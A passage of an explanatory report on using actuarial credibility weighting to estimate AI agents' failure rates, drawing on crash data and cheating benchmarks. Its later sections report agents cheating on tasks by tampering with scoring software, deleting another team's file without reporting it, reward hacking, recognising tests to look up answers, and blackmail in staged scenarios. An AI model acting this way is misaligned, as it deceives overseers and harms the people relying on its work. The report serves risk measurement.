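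In the Bayesian version, the group contributes the equivalent of 3.44 crashes in 3.125 million km. Adding fleet C's 2 crashes in 5 million km gives 5.44 crashes in 8.125 million km, which is again 0.67 per million km. The resulting gamma distribution also gives a 95% range for fleet C's true rate, from 0.23 to 1.34. Fleet C's data alone would give a range of 0.05 to 1.44. Someone who worries more about underestimating the rate than overestimating it, as a safety regulator might, can use a high percentile of the distribution instead of its mean. For fleet C the 95th percentile is 1.2, slightly above the group mean, so two crashes in 5 million km are not strong evidence that the fleet is safer than average.

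Multiplying the three estimates by the exposures gives 21.85 crashes, but 22 happened, so an insurer that charged these rates would collect slightly too little. OpenActTexts corrects this by averaging the fleets' own rates, weighted by their Z values, and using the result, 1.12, as the group mean in the formula. The estimates rise to 1.03, 1.66 and 0.68, and the total becomes exactly 22. Van Rijn and colleagues use the same kind of mean in their life insurance model.

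### How uncertain is the weight?

The estimate of the between-fleet variance, τ², is very rough because it comes from only three fleets. If all three had the same true rate, their records would still differ this much about 5% of the time. If one of fleet B's crashes had happened to fleet C instead, B would have had 9 crashes and C would have had 3. The estimate of τ² would then have dropped from 0.352 to 0.128, the weight on B's own record from 0.62 to 0.37, and B's estimate from 1.65 to 1.36.

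If two crashes had moved, leaving B with 8 and C with 4, S would be 1.8, less than the 2.2 that luck alone would produce on average, and the estimated variance would be −0.032. A variance can't be negative, so the usual remedy is to set the estimate to zero. This makes K infinite and Z zero, so every fleet gets the group mean of 1.1. The remedy is reasonable when the group has many members with long records, because a negative estimate is then good evidence that the members are very similar. With three fleets, it mostly shows that there are too few data to measure the differences. OpenActTexts concludes that the method can't supply the weights in such cases. It also mentions that actuaries sometimes choose K by judgement, and for a small pool a value from a larger group of similar members is probably safer than zero variance.

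The Poisson assumption can also cause errors. If crashes come in clusters, for example because a software fault affects many vehicles at once, luck produces more spread than the Poisson formula allows for, and the actuary mistakes the extra spread for real differences between fleets. If the sampling variance in the example were twice the Poisson value, the between-fleet variance would be 0.176, K would be 12.5 million km, and the weight on B's own record would be only 0.29. Instead of assuming that the sampling variance equals the mean, the actuary can estimate it from how much each member's rate changes between periods, but this requires members to report counts for each period rather than only totals.

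The usual formula produces a single Z with no margin of error. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, counts this among the method's main weaknesses. He recommends a Bayesian version that gives a range for each weight, since a short and volatile history may not contain enough data to distinguish a Z of 0.1 from a Z of 0.4. He also notes that an error in Z changes the estimate in proportion to the gap between a member's own rate and the group mean. The choice of Z hardly matters for fleet A, whose estimate always falls between 1.0 and 1.1, but fleet B's estimate can range from 1.1 to 2.0.

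### Exchangeable members and stable risks

The derivation treats the members' true rates as independent draws from one distribution. This requires the members to be exchangeable, meaning that before looking at the records, the actuary has no reason to expect a higher rate from one member than from another. If fleet B works in crowded city centres while A and C drive on motorways, the actuary should expect B to crash more, and should not pull its rate down towards an average of mostly motorway driving. The actuary could instead compare B with other city fleets, or adjust the group mean for the type of road. Exchangeability is harder to judge for AI developers because their agents do such different work.

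Exchangeability can also fail when rates vary with members' size. A group mean weighted by exposure mostly reflects the largest members. In the insurance data that Morris studied, small and medium-sized companies tended to have lower claims relative to premiums than large ones. Replacing their own averages with the overall mean would have overstated that ratio by about 6% for the small companies and 26% for the medium-sized ones. If a few large developers supplied most of the exposure in an AI pool, the group mean could similarly overstate or understate the small developers' failure rates.

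The method also requires each member's risk to stay the same over time. Bühlmann noted that his model keeps this assumption even though it lets risk differ between members, and he urged other actuaries to study risks that follow a trend. Mowbray had already cautioned that even a dependable rate would predict later experience only if conditions stayed the same, and gave the example of workers gradually becoming more willing to claim compensation. A developer that replaces the model inside its agent every few months would depart from this assumption far more than most employers do.

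Because risks change over time, actuaries often give older years less weight. With a decay factor of 0.5, for instance, last year's data count in full, the previous year's count half and those from the year before that count a quarter. This keeps the estimate up to date but in effect bases it on less data. Actuaries usually choose the factor by judgement, so two actuaries can reach different rates from the same records.

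### A test on 96 insurers

Morris tested the Bühlmann–Straub method on the commercial vehicle insurance business of 96 American companies. He treated each company as a member of the group, using its premium income as the exposure and its loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) as the rate. He fitted the models to data from 2001 to 2005, with earlier years as background, and used them to predict 2006 and 2007.

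To check the predictions, he calculated how much actual results differed between companies for each unit of difference in the predictions. Ideally, this slope is 1. Under the standard method it was 1.03 for large companies but 4.0 for the smallest third, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.5 to 4.9. The small companies differed from one another about four times as much as the method predicted, because it gave their own records too little weight and so pulled their predictions too close to the group mean.

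The cause was the use of a single value of K for all the companies. K was 17,547, in thousands of dollars of premium, when estimated from all the companies together. When estimated separately for each third, it was 577 for the small companies, 9,163 for the medium-sized and 51,360 for the large. A typical small company got a Z of 0.16 with the shared K and 0.85 with the K for its own size. K may have increased with size partly because larger records were noisier than the theory assumes. A company with ten times the premium should have a tenth of the sampling variance, but in these data it had about a quarter.

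Morris proposes a more flexible weight based on the logistic function:

Z = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + b × log E)))

With b = 1 and a = −log K, the formula for Z becomes E/(E + K). A smaller b makes Z rise more slowly with exposure, which is equivalent to letting K grow with the size of the company. His model estimates a and b together with the decay factor and a group mean that varies with size, so that each can adjust to the others. The fitted weights hardly depended on size, ranging from 0.61 to 0.67. The decay factor fell from 0.60 for small companies to 0.13 for large ones, whose most recent year was by far the most informative.

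The new model brought the slope for small companies to 0.99. It reduced the overall squared prediction error, weighted by premium, by 25% relative to the standard method (90% interval: 7% to 42%). The reduction was 27% when both methods used the actual industry average for the year they were predicting, which an insurer would not know in advance. The table compares the new model with simpler repairs to the standard method, all using that actual average.

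| Change to the standard method | Error, all companies | Error, small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate K for each size | −6% | −41% |
| Separate K, group mean that varies with size, and decay | −26% | −21% |
| Logistic model by Morris | −27% | −38% |

For small companies, a separate K for each size does slightly better than the full model and is much simpler. The overall improvement comes mainly from large companies, which had 91% of the premium, and from giving their older years less weight. In a second line of business, general liability insurance, the same version of the logistic model did 1.3% worse than the standard method. Therefore, the evidence that a single K can work poorly for small companies is stronger than the evidence for this replacement.

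The data also favour small companies' own records in a way that may not apply elsewhere. Morris kept only companies with business in all ten years from 1998 to 2007, and many of those he dropped were small. The companies that remained were probably steadier than average, which would make their past results better predictors of their future ones. He acknowledges that this could make the weights given to their own records too high.

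A pool of AI developers shouldn't copy a weight of 0.6 for its small members. Even a small insurer's yearly loss ratio usually combines many claims, but a small developer may have no failures at all, and its record then mostly reflects chance. The pool could use the same test, checking predictions against later results separately for small and large members, but it would need far more data than a few small firms could supply. At one failure per million tasks, sixty developers with 50,000 tasks each would expect three failures in total, too few to show whether the weights were right.

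## What would credibility weighting tell a small AI developer?

As a hypothetical example, suppose the developers in a pool fail 10 times per million tasks on average, and their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 8 per million. For Poisson counts, the credibility constant is the group mean divided by the between-developer variance:

K = 0.00001/0.000008² ≈ 156,000 tasks

A small developer has completed 50,000 tasks without a failure. Its credibility factor is Z = 50,000/(50,000 + 156,000) = 0.24, and its estimated failure rate is

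0.24 × 0 + 0.76 × 10 = 7.6 per million

Calculating an upper bound requires an assumption about how the true rates are distributed. If that distribution is gamma, the group contributes the equivalent of 1.56 failures in 156,000 tasks. Adding the developer's own tasks gives 1.56 failures in 206,000 tasks. The developer's true rate then has a 95% probability of being below about 19 per million. Applying the rule of three to the developer's own record alone gives a bound of 60 per million.

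| Tasks without a failure | Z | Estimate per million | 95% bound with the pool | 95% bound from own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 26 | none |
| 50,000 | 0.24 | 7.6 | 19 | 60 |
| 200,000 | 0.56 | 4.4 | 11 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 0.76 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the improvement in the bound from 60 to 19 comes from the group's data, since a newcomer with no record would already have a bound of 26. The developer's 50,000 tasks without a failure add little because about 65% of the developers in such a pool would have no failures after that many tasks. A single failure would have raised the estimate from 7.6 to 12.4, while the developer's own observed rate would have risen from 0 to 20.

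For a developer of this size, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 14 per million if the developer relies on its own record, 8 if it uses the group mean, and 7 if it uses the weighted average. Here too, the developer gains a lot from knowing the group mean and only a little more from the weighting.

After about 500,000 clean tasks, the pool no longer lowers the bound. The pool's bound is also only as reliable as the assumed distribution of rates, while the rule of three works whatever the true rate is.

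### When failures are rarer

For Poisson counts, the formula for Z can be rewritten to show what it depends on. Let m be the number of failures that the developer would expect if it failed at the group's average rate, and let c be the relative spread, which is the standard deviation of the true rates divided by their mean. Then

Z = mc²/(mc² + 1)

In the example, m is 0.5 and c is 0.8, so mc² is 0.32 and Z is 0.32/1.32 = 0.24. If failures become rarer and the relative spread stays the same, m shrinks, and so does Z. The last column below shows how long a developer with 10,000 tasks a day would need to reach a Z of 0.5.

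| Group mean per million | K (tasks) | Z after 50,000 tasks | Estimate if none failed | Time to reach Z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156,000 | 0.24 | 7.6 | 16 days |
| 1 | 1.56 million | 0.03 | 0.97 | 5 months |
| 0.1 | 15.6 million | 0.003 | 0.0997 | 4.3 years |

In the bottom row, where failures are 100 times rarer than in the example, the developer's estimate is the group mean. An insurer could still use that figure to set a price, but it contains almost no information about this developer.

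The relative spread matters even more, because the formula squares it. With a group mean of 10 per million, a relative spread of 0.2 would give the small developer a Z of 0.02 and an estimate of 9.8 per million, while a relative spread of 3 would give it a Z of 0.82 and an estimate of 1.8. The developer's record is the same in both cases, so a pool needs to measure how much its members differ before it can give any small member a reliable estimate.

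For common outcomes, new data outweighs the starting estimate much sooner than for rare failures. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, used the same kind of weighting to predict how often an AI system would succeed on a new benchmark, starting from an average of its results elsewhere. With their K of only 2, the system's results on the new benchmark have 94% of the weight after 31 observed outcomes. A K of 2 makes sense when success rates range widely between 0 and 1, as they do across benchmarks. In their tests on 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, it gave better predictions than a K of 8 or 32, although they had tuned the method on the same pairs.

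Ergun and colleagues also found that an average from 17.7 million earlier responses was no better as a starting point than assuming a 50% success rate. New results replaced the starting point so quickly that it hardly mattered. A small developer's estimate of a rare failure rate may stay close to its starting point for years, so the group mean that a pool supplies as that starting point has to be accurate.

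### A dangerous agent with a clean record

Suppose the small developer's agent fails 40 times per million tasks, four times the group mean. On average, it would fail twice in 50,000 tasks, but there is a 13.5% chance (e^−2) that it doesn't fail at all. If it doesn't, the pooled estimate would be 7.6 failures per million, less than a fifth of the true rate, and the upper bound of 19 would also be far too low.

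Even if the agent failed twice, as expected, the estimate would be only 17. The estimate would reach 40 only after seven failures, and the chance of seeing that many in 50,000 tasks is less than 0.5%. The method can also overestimate. A developer whose agent fails once per million tasks has a 95% chance of seeing no failures, in which case its estimate would also be 7.6, nearly eight times too high.

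Such errors can occur because the formula minimises the average squared error across the pool. If the true rates follow the gamma distribution in the example, only about one developer in 150 has a rate above 40 per million. But the mean and standard deviation alone don't determine how common dangerous agents are. Suppose that nine developers in ten have a rate of 7.3 per million and the tenth has a rate of 34. The mean and standard deviation are still 10 and 8, so the formula gives the same estimates, even though far more developers have very high rates.

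Hospital statisticians have the same problem when they compare death rates. *Fixed Effects Modelling for Provider Mortality Outcomes*, a study of intensive care in Australia and New Zealand, discusses warnings that pulling hospitals' results towards the average hides some of the variation in their performance. This is especially worrying if small hospitals are worse than average. *Exploring relationships between in-hospital mortality and hospital case volume using random forest* used data from more than 230 German hospitals and found the highest predicted death rates at those with few cases. Pulling those hospitals' results towards the overall average would make them look safer than they are.

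The insurers that Morris studied showed the opposite pattern: the smaller companies had lower claims relative to premiums. Nobody knows which pattern small AI developers would follow. A pool could find out by combining the records of all its small members, if the failures were common enough. At a rate of 10 failures per million tasks, sixty developers with 50,000 tasks each would expect 30 failures in total, so a true rate twice as high would probably be visible. At 1 per million they would expect only three, and a doubling of the rate would probably not show.

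A regulator worried about the occasional dangerous agent should therefore look at both bounds. The estimate of 7.6 is reasonable for pricing many developers together. But the developer's own tests show only that its rate is probably below 60, and joining a pool does not make its agent safer.

### When only a few developers contribute

A pool may well consist of a few large companies. With six contributors, the standard error of the group mean is at least 8/√6 = 3.3 per million, because six developers can happen to be safer or more dangerous than developers in general. If each contributes a million tasks, the standard error is already down to 3.5, so more tasks from the same six would barely reduce it. Halving the standard error would take 24 developers.

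This adds little error to any one estimate. The small developer's typical error rises from 7.0 to about 7.4 per million, since most of the error comes from not knowing how that developer differs from the others. It matters more to an insurer that covers many small developers, because the same error in the group mean affects all their estimates. If the six contributors averaged 6.7 per million when the true mean was 10, the insurer would tend to undercharge all its small customers, and signing up more of them would increase its losses.

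The spread is even harder to estimate from six developers. If their true rates had an observed standard deviation of 8 and roughly followed a normal curve, the 95% interval for the real standard deviation would run from about 5 to 20. The small developer's Z could then range from 0.11 to 0.66, and its estimate from 8.9 down to 3.4.

### When nobody has seen a failure

If no member has recorded a failure, the observed group mean and spread are both zero, so K is undefined. The group can then use only the rule of three, which gives sixty developers with 50,000 clean tasks each a joint upper bound of 1 failure per million tasks.

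That bound applies to the average rate across the pool's tasks. One member could have a rate of 40 per million while the other fifty-nine never failed, and the average would be only 0.67 per million. The chance of this pool recording no failures would again be 13.5%. An actuary could estimate each member's rate by assuming a distribution of true rates, but the estimates would mostly reflect that assumption.

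A pool also can't count a kind of failure that nobody has thought to define. Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet observed the "missing mass". A standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 3 million tasks had produced 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next task would produce a new kind would be about 4 in a million.

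*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds on the missing mass for developers who are deciding whether to release a system. The bounds hold even if the developer decides when to stop testing based on the results, whereas an ordinary bound can mislead if the developer keeps testing until its record looks good. However, the bounds only limit how often new behaviour will occur, and that behaviour could be harmless or very harmful.

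### Waymo's crashes in four cities

The closest real application concerns driverless taxis. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied credibility weighting to crashes of Waymo vehicles, with four American cities as the members of the group. The aim was to help insurers price liability coverage when Waymo enters a city where it has no record.

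The crash counts come from reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Many of the crashes are very minor. Waymo calculates that about 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Since NHTSA changed its reporting rule on 16 June 2025, a crash without injuries has had to cause more than $1,000 of damage to be reportable, unless only one vehicle was involved or the automated vehicle struck something (Waymo, 2025). Jang's data start in the same month, so nearly all of them should follow the new rule.

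Waymo reported 648 crashes in the four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The reports don't include miles driven, so Jang estimated a total of about 116 million from figures Waymo publishes. He then applied the Bühlmann–Straub method to the city totals. Rates and estimates are in crashes per million miles.

| City | Crashes | Miles (million) | Own rate | Z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
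| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.6 | | |

The weights correspond to a K of about 56 million miles, which is surprisingly high. With a Poisson sampling variance, the same crashes and miles would give a K of about 0.7 million miles and weights of 0.91 to 0.99. Jang instead estimated the sampling variance from how much the crash rate varied between quarters and software versions within each city, which was far more than chance would produce. Some of this variation may come from real changes in safety, and some probably comes from errors in the estimated miles.

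The division of miles between the cities matters. Jang used each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven by December 2025, which overstates Phoenix, Waymo's oldest market, and understates Austin, where it started in 2024. EVMagz reported the cities' totals through June 2025, and Waymo published those through March 2026. The difference gives the miles driven during most of the period. Phoenix had about 29% of these miles, compared with 40% in Jang's data, and Austin had 10.5%, compared with 6.3%. The four cities' total for those nine months alone was about 119 million miles, so 116 million is probably also too low for the whole period.

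Splitting the same 116 million miles according to these newer shares gives 7.0 crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 6.1 in Austin, 5.4 in Los Angeles and 4.0 in Phoenix. The highest rate is now 1.7 times the lowest instead of 3.5 times, and the estimated between-city variance (assuming Poisson sampling variance) falls by more than three-quarters. Austin no longer stands out, which fits Waymo's figures for crashes that caused injuries, where Austin has the lowest rate of the four cities at 0.52 per million miles. Errors in AI developers' reported exposures could inflate a pool's estimated variance in the same way.

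Insurers would have even less data than these crash counts suggest, since most crashes don't lead to a claim against the operator. Jang cites an earlier study that found 11 liability claims in 25.3 million miles, or 0.43 per million, about a thirteenth of the crash rate. Assuming the same relative spread and Poisson counts, K would be 13 times higher for claims. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths are even rarer. Waymo's figures imply only about three in 271 million miles, and none in three of its five cities, which is too few to estimate how much cities differ.

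### Software versions

Jang also fitted a more detailed Bayesian model that multiplies a baseline crash rate by factors for the city, the software version and features such as street layout and weather. The estimated factors for the four cities were all between 0.98 and 1.09. The software versions differed much more, with a factor of 6.1 for the most common version and about 0.4 for each of the other two. If these figures were right, the most common version would crash about 14 to 16 times as often as the others.

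This is hard to believe. The most common version accounts for about 99% of the crash records, and there are no public figures for how many miles each version drove. A version can look dangerous only because it drove more of the miles than the model assumed. The uncertainty is also large, since the standard error of each version's factor is at least 0.7 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a factor of two. An AI developer that changes its model every few months would need to report the number of tasks for each version separately to avoid the same problem.

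### Predicting a city that the model has not seen

To test the method, Jang left out one city at a time, fitted the models to the other three and predicted the number of crashes in the missing city. Each model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual number, so scores closer to zero are better. The single pool assumes that all cities have the same crash rate. The partial pooling models let each city have its own rate but pull it towards the others.

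| City left out | Single pool | Partial pooling | Partial pooling with learned similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −16.99 | −6.63 | −6.95 |
| Phoenix | −86.94 | −5.78 | −5.95 |
| Los Angeles | −13.36 | −7.62 | −7.43 |
| Austin | −15.87 | −8.16 | −9.84 |
| Total | −133.16 | −28.19 | −30.17 |

Two other versions of partial pooling scored −29.57 and −30.23. The single pool scored so badly mainly because of Phoenix. The other three cities averaged 7.4 crashes per million miles, which implies about 345 crashes in Phoenix, but only 134 happened. The single pool also predicted a very narrow range, and the score heavily penalizes narrow predictions that turn out wrong. Partial pooling did better because it allowed for a new city being different from the others.

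Part of the gap comes from how the miles were divided. With the newer shares, the single pool would predict about 206 crashes in Phoenix and score roughly −18 there instead of −87. That is still clearly worse than partial pooling, though by a much smaller margin, so the conclusion probably holds.

Jang's abstract describes the result as a win over "no pooling", but the losing model pools everything. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) compared the same two approaches on a much larger set of road crashes, grouped into seven road types. Partial pooling won by 4,780 points on a similar logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 225. That study didn't test separate estimates for each group either. Both results are good evidence against assuming that all members have the same rate. They don't show how much partial pooling helps a member with a short record, compared with using that record alone,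 which is what a small developer would want to know.

### Giving more weight to similar members

Data from similar cities might predict a new city's crash rate better than the average of all cities. To measure similarity, Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 small areas and trained a neural network on their streets, population and records of fatal crashes by human drivers. The network gives similar codes to areas where human drivers crash at similar rates. Comparing the cities' average codes gives a similarity score of up to 1. Phoenix and Austin score 0.91, San Francisco and Boston 0.87, and San Francisco and Los Angeles 0.54. In the model, Jang then assumes that similar cities tend to be above or below the average crash rate together.

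In the test on real crashes, this learned similarity didn't help. To find out whether the idea was wrong or there was too little data, Jang simulated crashes in cities whose rates did follow the similarity scores. With four cities and 648 crashes, about a quarter of the simulated tests still showed no advantage over ordinary partial pooling. More crashes wouldn't have solved this, because most of the noise came from having only four cities.

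With 40 crashes in each city, he needed about twelve cities before the test favoured the learned similarity over a cruder measure 80% of the time. This was a best case, because the similarity scores were correct by design. A pool that gave more weight to developers whose agents do similar work would probably need at least that many members to tell whether its measure of similarity was any good.

### Why the forecasts for new cities are too low

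Jang used the model to forecast crash rates in three cities that were not in the data. The last column shows his forecasts multiplied by 6.1, the factor for the most common software version.

| City | Forecast per million miles | 95% interval | Forecast with the version factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 7.2 |

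The original forecasts for Miami, Denver and Boston are far below the rate in every city where Waymo was observed, even the 2.9 in Phoenix. They are low because the formula for new cities leaves out the software version, not because these cities are safer. The formula includes the baseline, the city's features and its similarity to other cities. The baseline is only about 1 crash per million miles, because the model attributes most of the observed crash rate to the most common version. With the version factor included, all three forecasts fall within the range of the observed rates.

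If Waymo entered a new city with new software, its version factor would be unknown, so the forecast should have a much wider interval. The formula leaves out this uncertainty too. An insurer that used the published forecast for Denver would expect about one crash in the first million miles, when around six would be more likely. Jang shows that three crashes in the first million miles would raise Denver's forecast from 0.98 to 1.76 and Miami's from 0.68 to 2.13. So even bad early results would leave the estimates too low. Comparing the forecasts with the group mean of 5.6 would have revealed the problem.

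### One operator, several cities

Having a single operator makes the four cities easier to pool than AI developers would be. Waymo counts crashes and miles the same way in each city and uses closely related software. Developers of AI agents would have different models, customers and reporting habits, and their failure rates could differ much more than Waymo's do between cities.

Data from driverless car companies can't yet be pooled in this way, because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It identified 89 Waymo crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have reported them to the police, along with 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, but IIHS could calculate a crash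 rate only for Waymo. An earlier study, *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021), did combine crashes from several companies, but it analysed their type and severity, which doesn't require mileage data.

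## Are different developers' failures similar enough to pool?

Credibility weighting requires the developers in a pool to be exchangeable, which means that before seeing the data, an actuary could swap their names in any way without changing any expectation about their failure rates.

Developers can be exchangeable even if their failure rates differ a thousandfold, as long as nobody could guess in advance which developers have high rates. The large between-developer variance then gives each developer's own record more weight. Exchangeability fails if everybody knows that agents that make payments fail more often than agents that summarise documents, even if the rates differ by at most a factor of two. The formula will then tend to underestimate the rate of any payments firm with a short record.

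### How much models differ

For at least one kind of failure, an actuary can now make a good guess in advance. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios, which run in 11 simulated environments with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the task and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

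The table shows nine of the 20 models. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
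| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of neighbouring models means little. But chance can't explain a range from 0.8% to 62.8% across the models.

The standard deviation of these nine rates is about 1.25 times their mean. The earlier example assumed a ratio of 0.8, which gave the small developer, with 50,000 clean tasks and a group mean of 10 failures per million, a credibility factor of 0.24. A ratio of 1.25 would raise that factor to 0.44 and lower the developer's estimated failure rate from 7.6 to 5.6 per million. The spread among all 20 models is probably smaller, because the nine include both extremes. Rare failures may vary more or less than cheating does.

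The results also suggest that a developer is too broad a unit. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which is nearly the full range in the table. Using Gemini 3.8 Flash to predict the rate of Gemini 4 Neon would have given eight times the actual rate, and using the average of the other eight models, 19.6%, would have given 2.5 times the actual rate. Part of this gap may reflect size rather than age, since Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models. Knowing the developer still helps somewhat, since OpenAI's models have the four lowest rates of all 20. A pool should therefore record failures by model version and treat the developer's other models as weaker evidence.

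A ranking of developers on one kind of failure may not apply to another. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. If an actuary raised Google's estimated rates for every kind of failure because of the cheating results, the estimates for prompt injection would become less accurate.

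Even a model version can be too broad a unit for pooling, because the same model does different jobs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* compares ways of pricing insurance for a simulated set of customers. With a single price per product, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. These amounts depend on the simulation's assumed loss sizes, and they concern the cost of failures more than their frequency. But the paper advises comparing agents that have the same defined role and the same limits on what they may do, which makes sense for failure rates too. Safeguards matter too. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar ability and age. The results varied dramatically, apparently because the developers used different safeguards.

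### Equal rates that look unequal

Some of the differences in a pool's data would come from how developers measure failures. Suppose developer A's and developer B's agents each complete 5 million tasks and truly fail 50 times, or 10 times per million. Outside attackers caused 10 of each agent's 50 failures.

Developer A's definition of failure covers all 50, and its monitors detect 80% of them, so it reports 40, or 8 per million. Developer B excludes the 10 that attackers caused and detects only 25% of the rest, so it reports 10, or 2 per million. B's agent looks four times safer than A's, although the two are equally dangerous.

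Credibility weighting doesn't correct this. In a pool of only A and B, the Bühlmann–Straub method would give each developer's own record a weight of 0.94 and estimate their rates at 7.8 and 2.2 per million. With ten times as much data, the weight would rise to 0.99. The method removes chance differences, but it can't distinguish lasting differences in measurement from differences in safety.

Audits of AI cheating show how large such differences can be. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited all 1,518 runs of 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't forbid cheating, 37.1% of successful runs involved it. Earlier audits had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs (NIST) and 3.4% of successful runs (a study called Meerkat). Some of this gap must come from differences in the models and in how hard the auditors looked, and some comes from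 the denominator. Without an instruction against cheating, Kouremetis's agents passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so cheating occurred in 37.1% of successful runs but 15.4% of all runs in that condition.

Instructions changed the agents' actual behaviour. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut what Kouremetis calls the propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Two firms using the same model could therefore have cheating rates that differ almost fourfold because one wrote stricter instructions. But four models cheated more under the strictest instructions, so an actuary couldn't correct for this by adjusting every firm's rate by the same factor.

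*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the AI-risk research institute MIRI, includes results much higher than Gray Swan's. The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of one programming test. The software company Cursor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution in 63% of its successes on a different programming test. Gray Swan's figures for later Opus models are 14.1% and 4.1%. The later models may well be more honest, but the tests differ too much to tell how much of the drop is due to that.

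### Combining tests with real use

Developers can produce as much evaluation data as they like, so adding it directly to deployment counts can give absurd results. Suppose a developer has recorded no failures in 50,000 real tasks and 5 failures in 125 staged tests. Adding them gives 5 failures in 50,125 trials, or about 100 per million. If the developer had run ten times as many tests with the same failure rate, the total would be 50 in 51,250, or about 976 per million, even though the agent would be just as safe.

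Adding test counts to real-use counts is valid only when a test task is as likely to fail as a real one. The tests must contain the same mix of tasks as real use, and the agent must have the same tools, safeguards and instructions. The developer must also detect failures equally well in both settings. OpenAI's replays of past conversations come closest to meeting these conditions, but their results were badly wrong for one misbehaviour because the replay software differed from the real product.

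If a test stages a rare situation, the actuary can multiply how often the situation occurs in real use by how often the agent fails in the test, instead of adding up observed failures. Suppose one real task in 100,000 involves a broken web page, and an agent does something unauthorised in 4% of staged cases. Broken pages would occur 10 times per million tasks and cause 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 failures. Pooling would help because dangerous situations are more common than the failures they cause. Sixty firms with 50,000 tasks each would together see about 30 broken pages, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 36%, but only about one resulting failure.

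In most other cases, evaluation data should be used only as a predictor of real failure rates. An actuary would examine how test scores relate to those rates across the pool, then use the rate predicted from a developer's score instead of the group mean. The tests can then be much harder than real work, as long as agents that do worse on them also tend to do worse in real use.

Comparing developers' test results becomes less reliable if models recognise tests and behave differently in them. Suppose two agents both fail in 1% of dangerous situations, in real use and in tests they don't recognise, but in only 0.1% of tests they do recognise. The measured failure rate would be 0.28% for an agent that recognises 80% of tests and 0.82% for one that recognises 20%. More trials would make both figures more precise without bringing them closer to 1%.

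Current models sometimes recognise tests. MIRI's survey describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online. Anthropic documented two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover the answers. Recognising the test caused the misbehaviour in this case, so recognition can increase misbehaviour as well as reduce it.

Training can also improve test scores more than it improves behaviour. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog found that models from several companies would resort to blackmail in staged scenarios. Anthropic later reported substantial progress on those tests, but the researchers still found worrying behaviour when they simulated new kinds of deployment. The new scenarios may simply be harder, so this doesn't prove that the progress was superficial. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*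 that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game alignment benchmarks. None of this evidence shows how much test recognition distorts the rates of serious failures in real use. The people running a pool could find out by comparing test scores with later failures, but until then they should give the scores limited weight.

Unplanned events in tests still count as incidents rather than evaluation data. For example, Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation in 2026.

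### Failures with a common cause

Three providers supply the models behind most deployments, so many members of a pool would depend on the same few models. A fault in one model could raise many members' failure rates at once.

The discount for near-duplicate test runs applies to developers too, and it follows from the variance of an average. If each developer's failure rate has variance σ² and any two developers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over k developers is

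σ²/k × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

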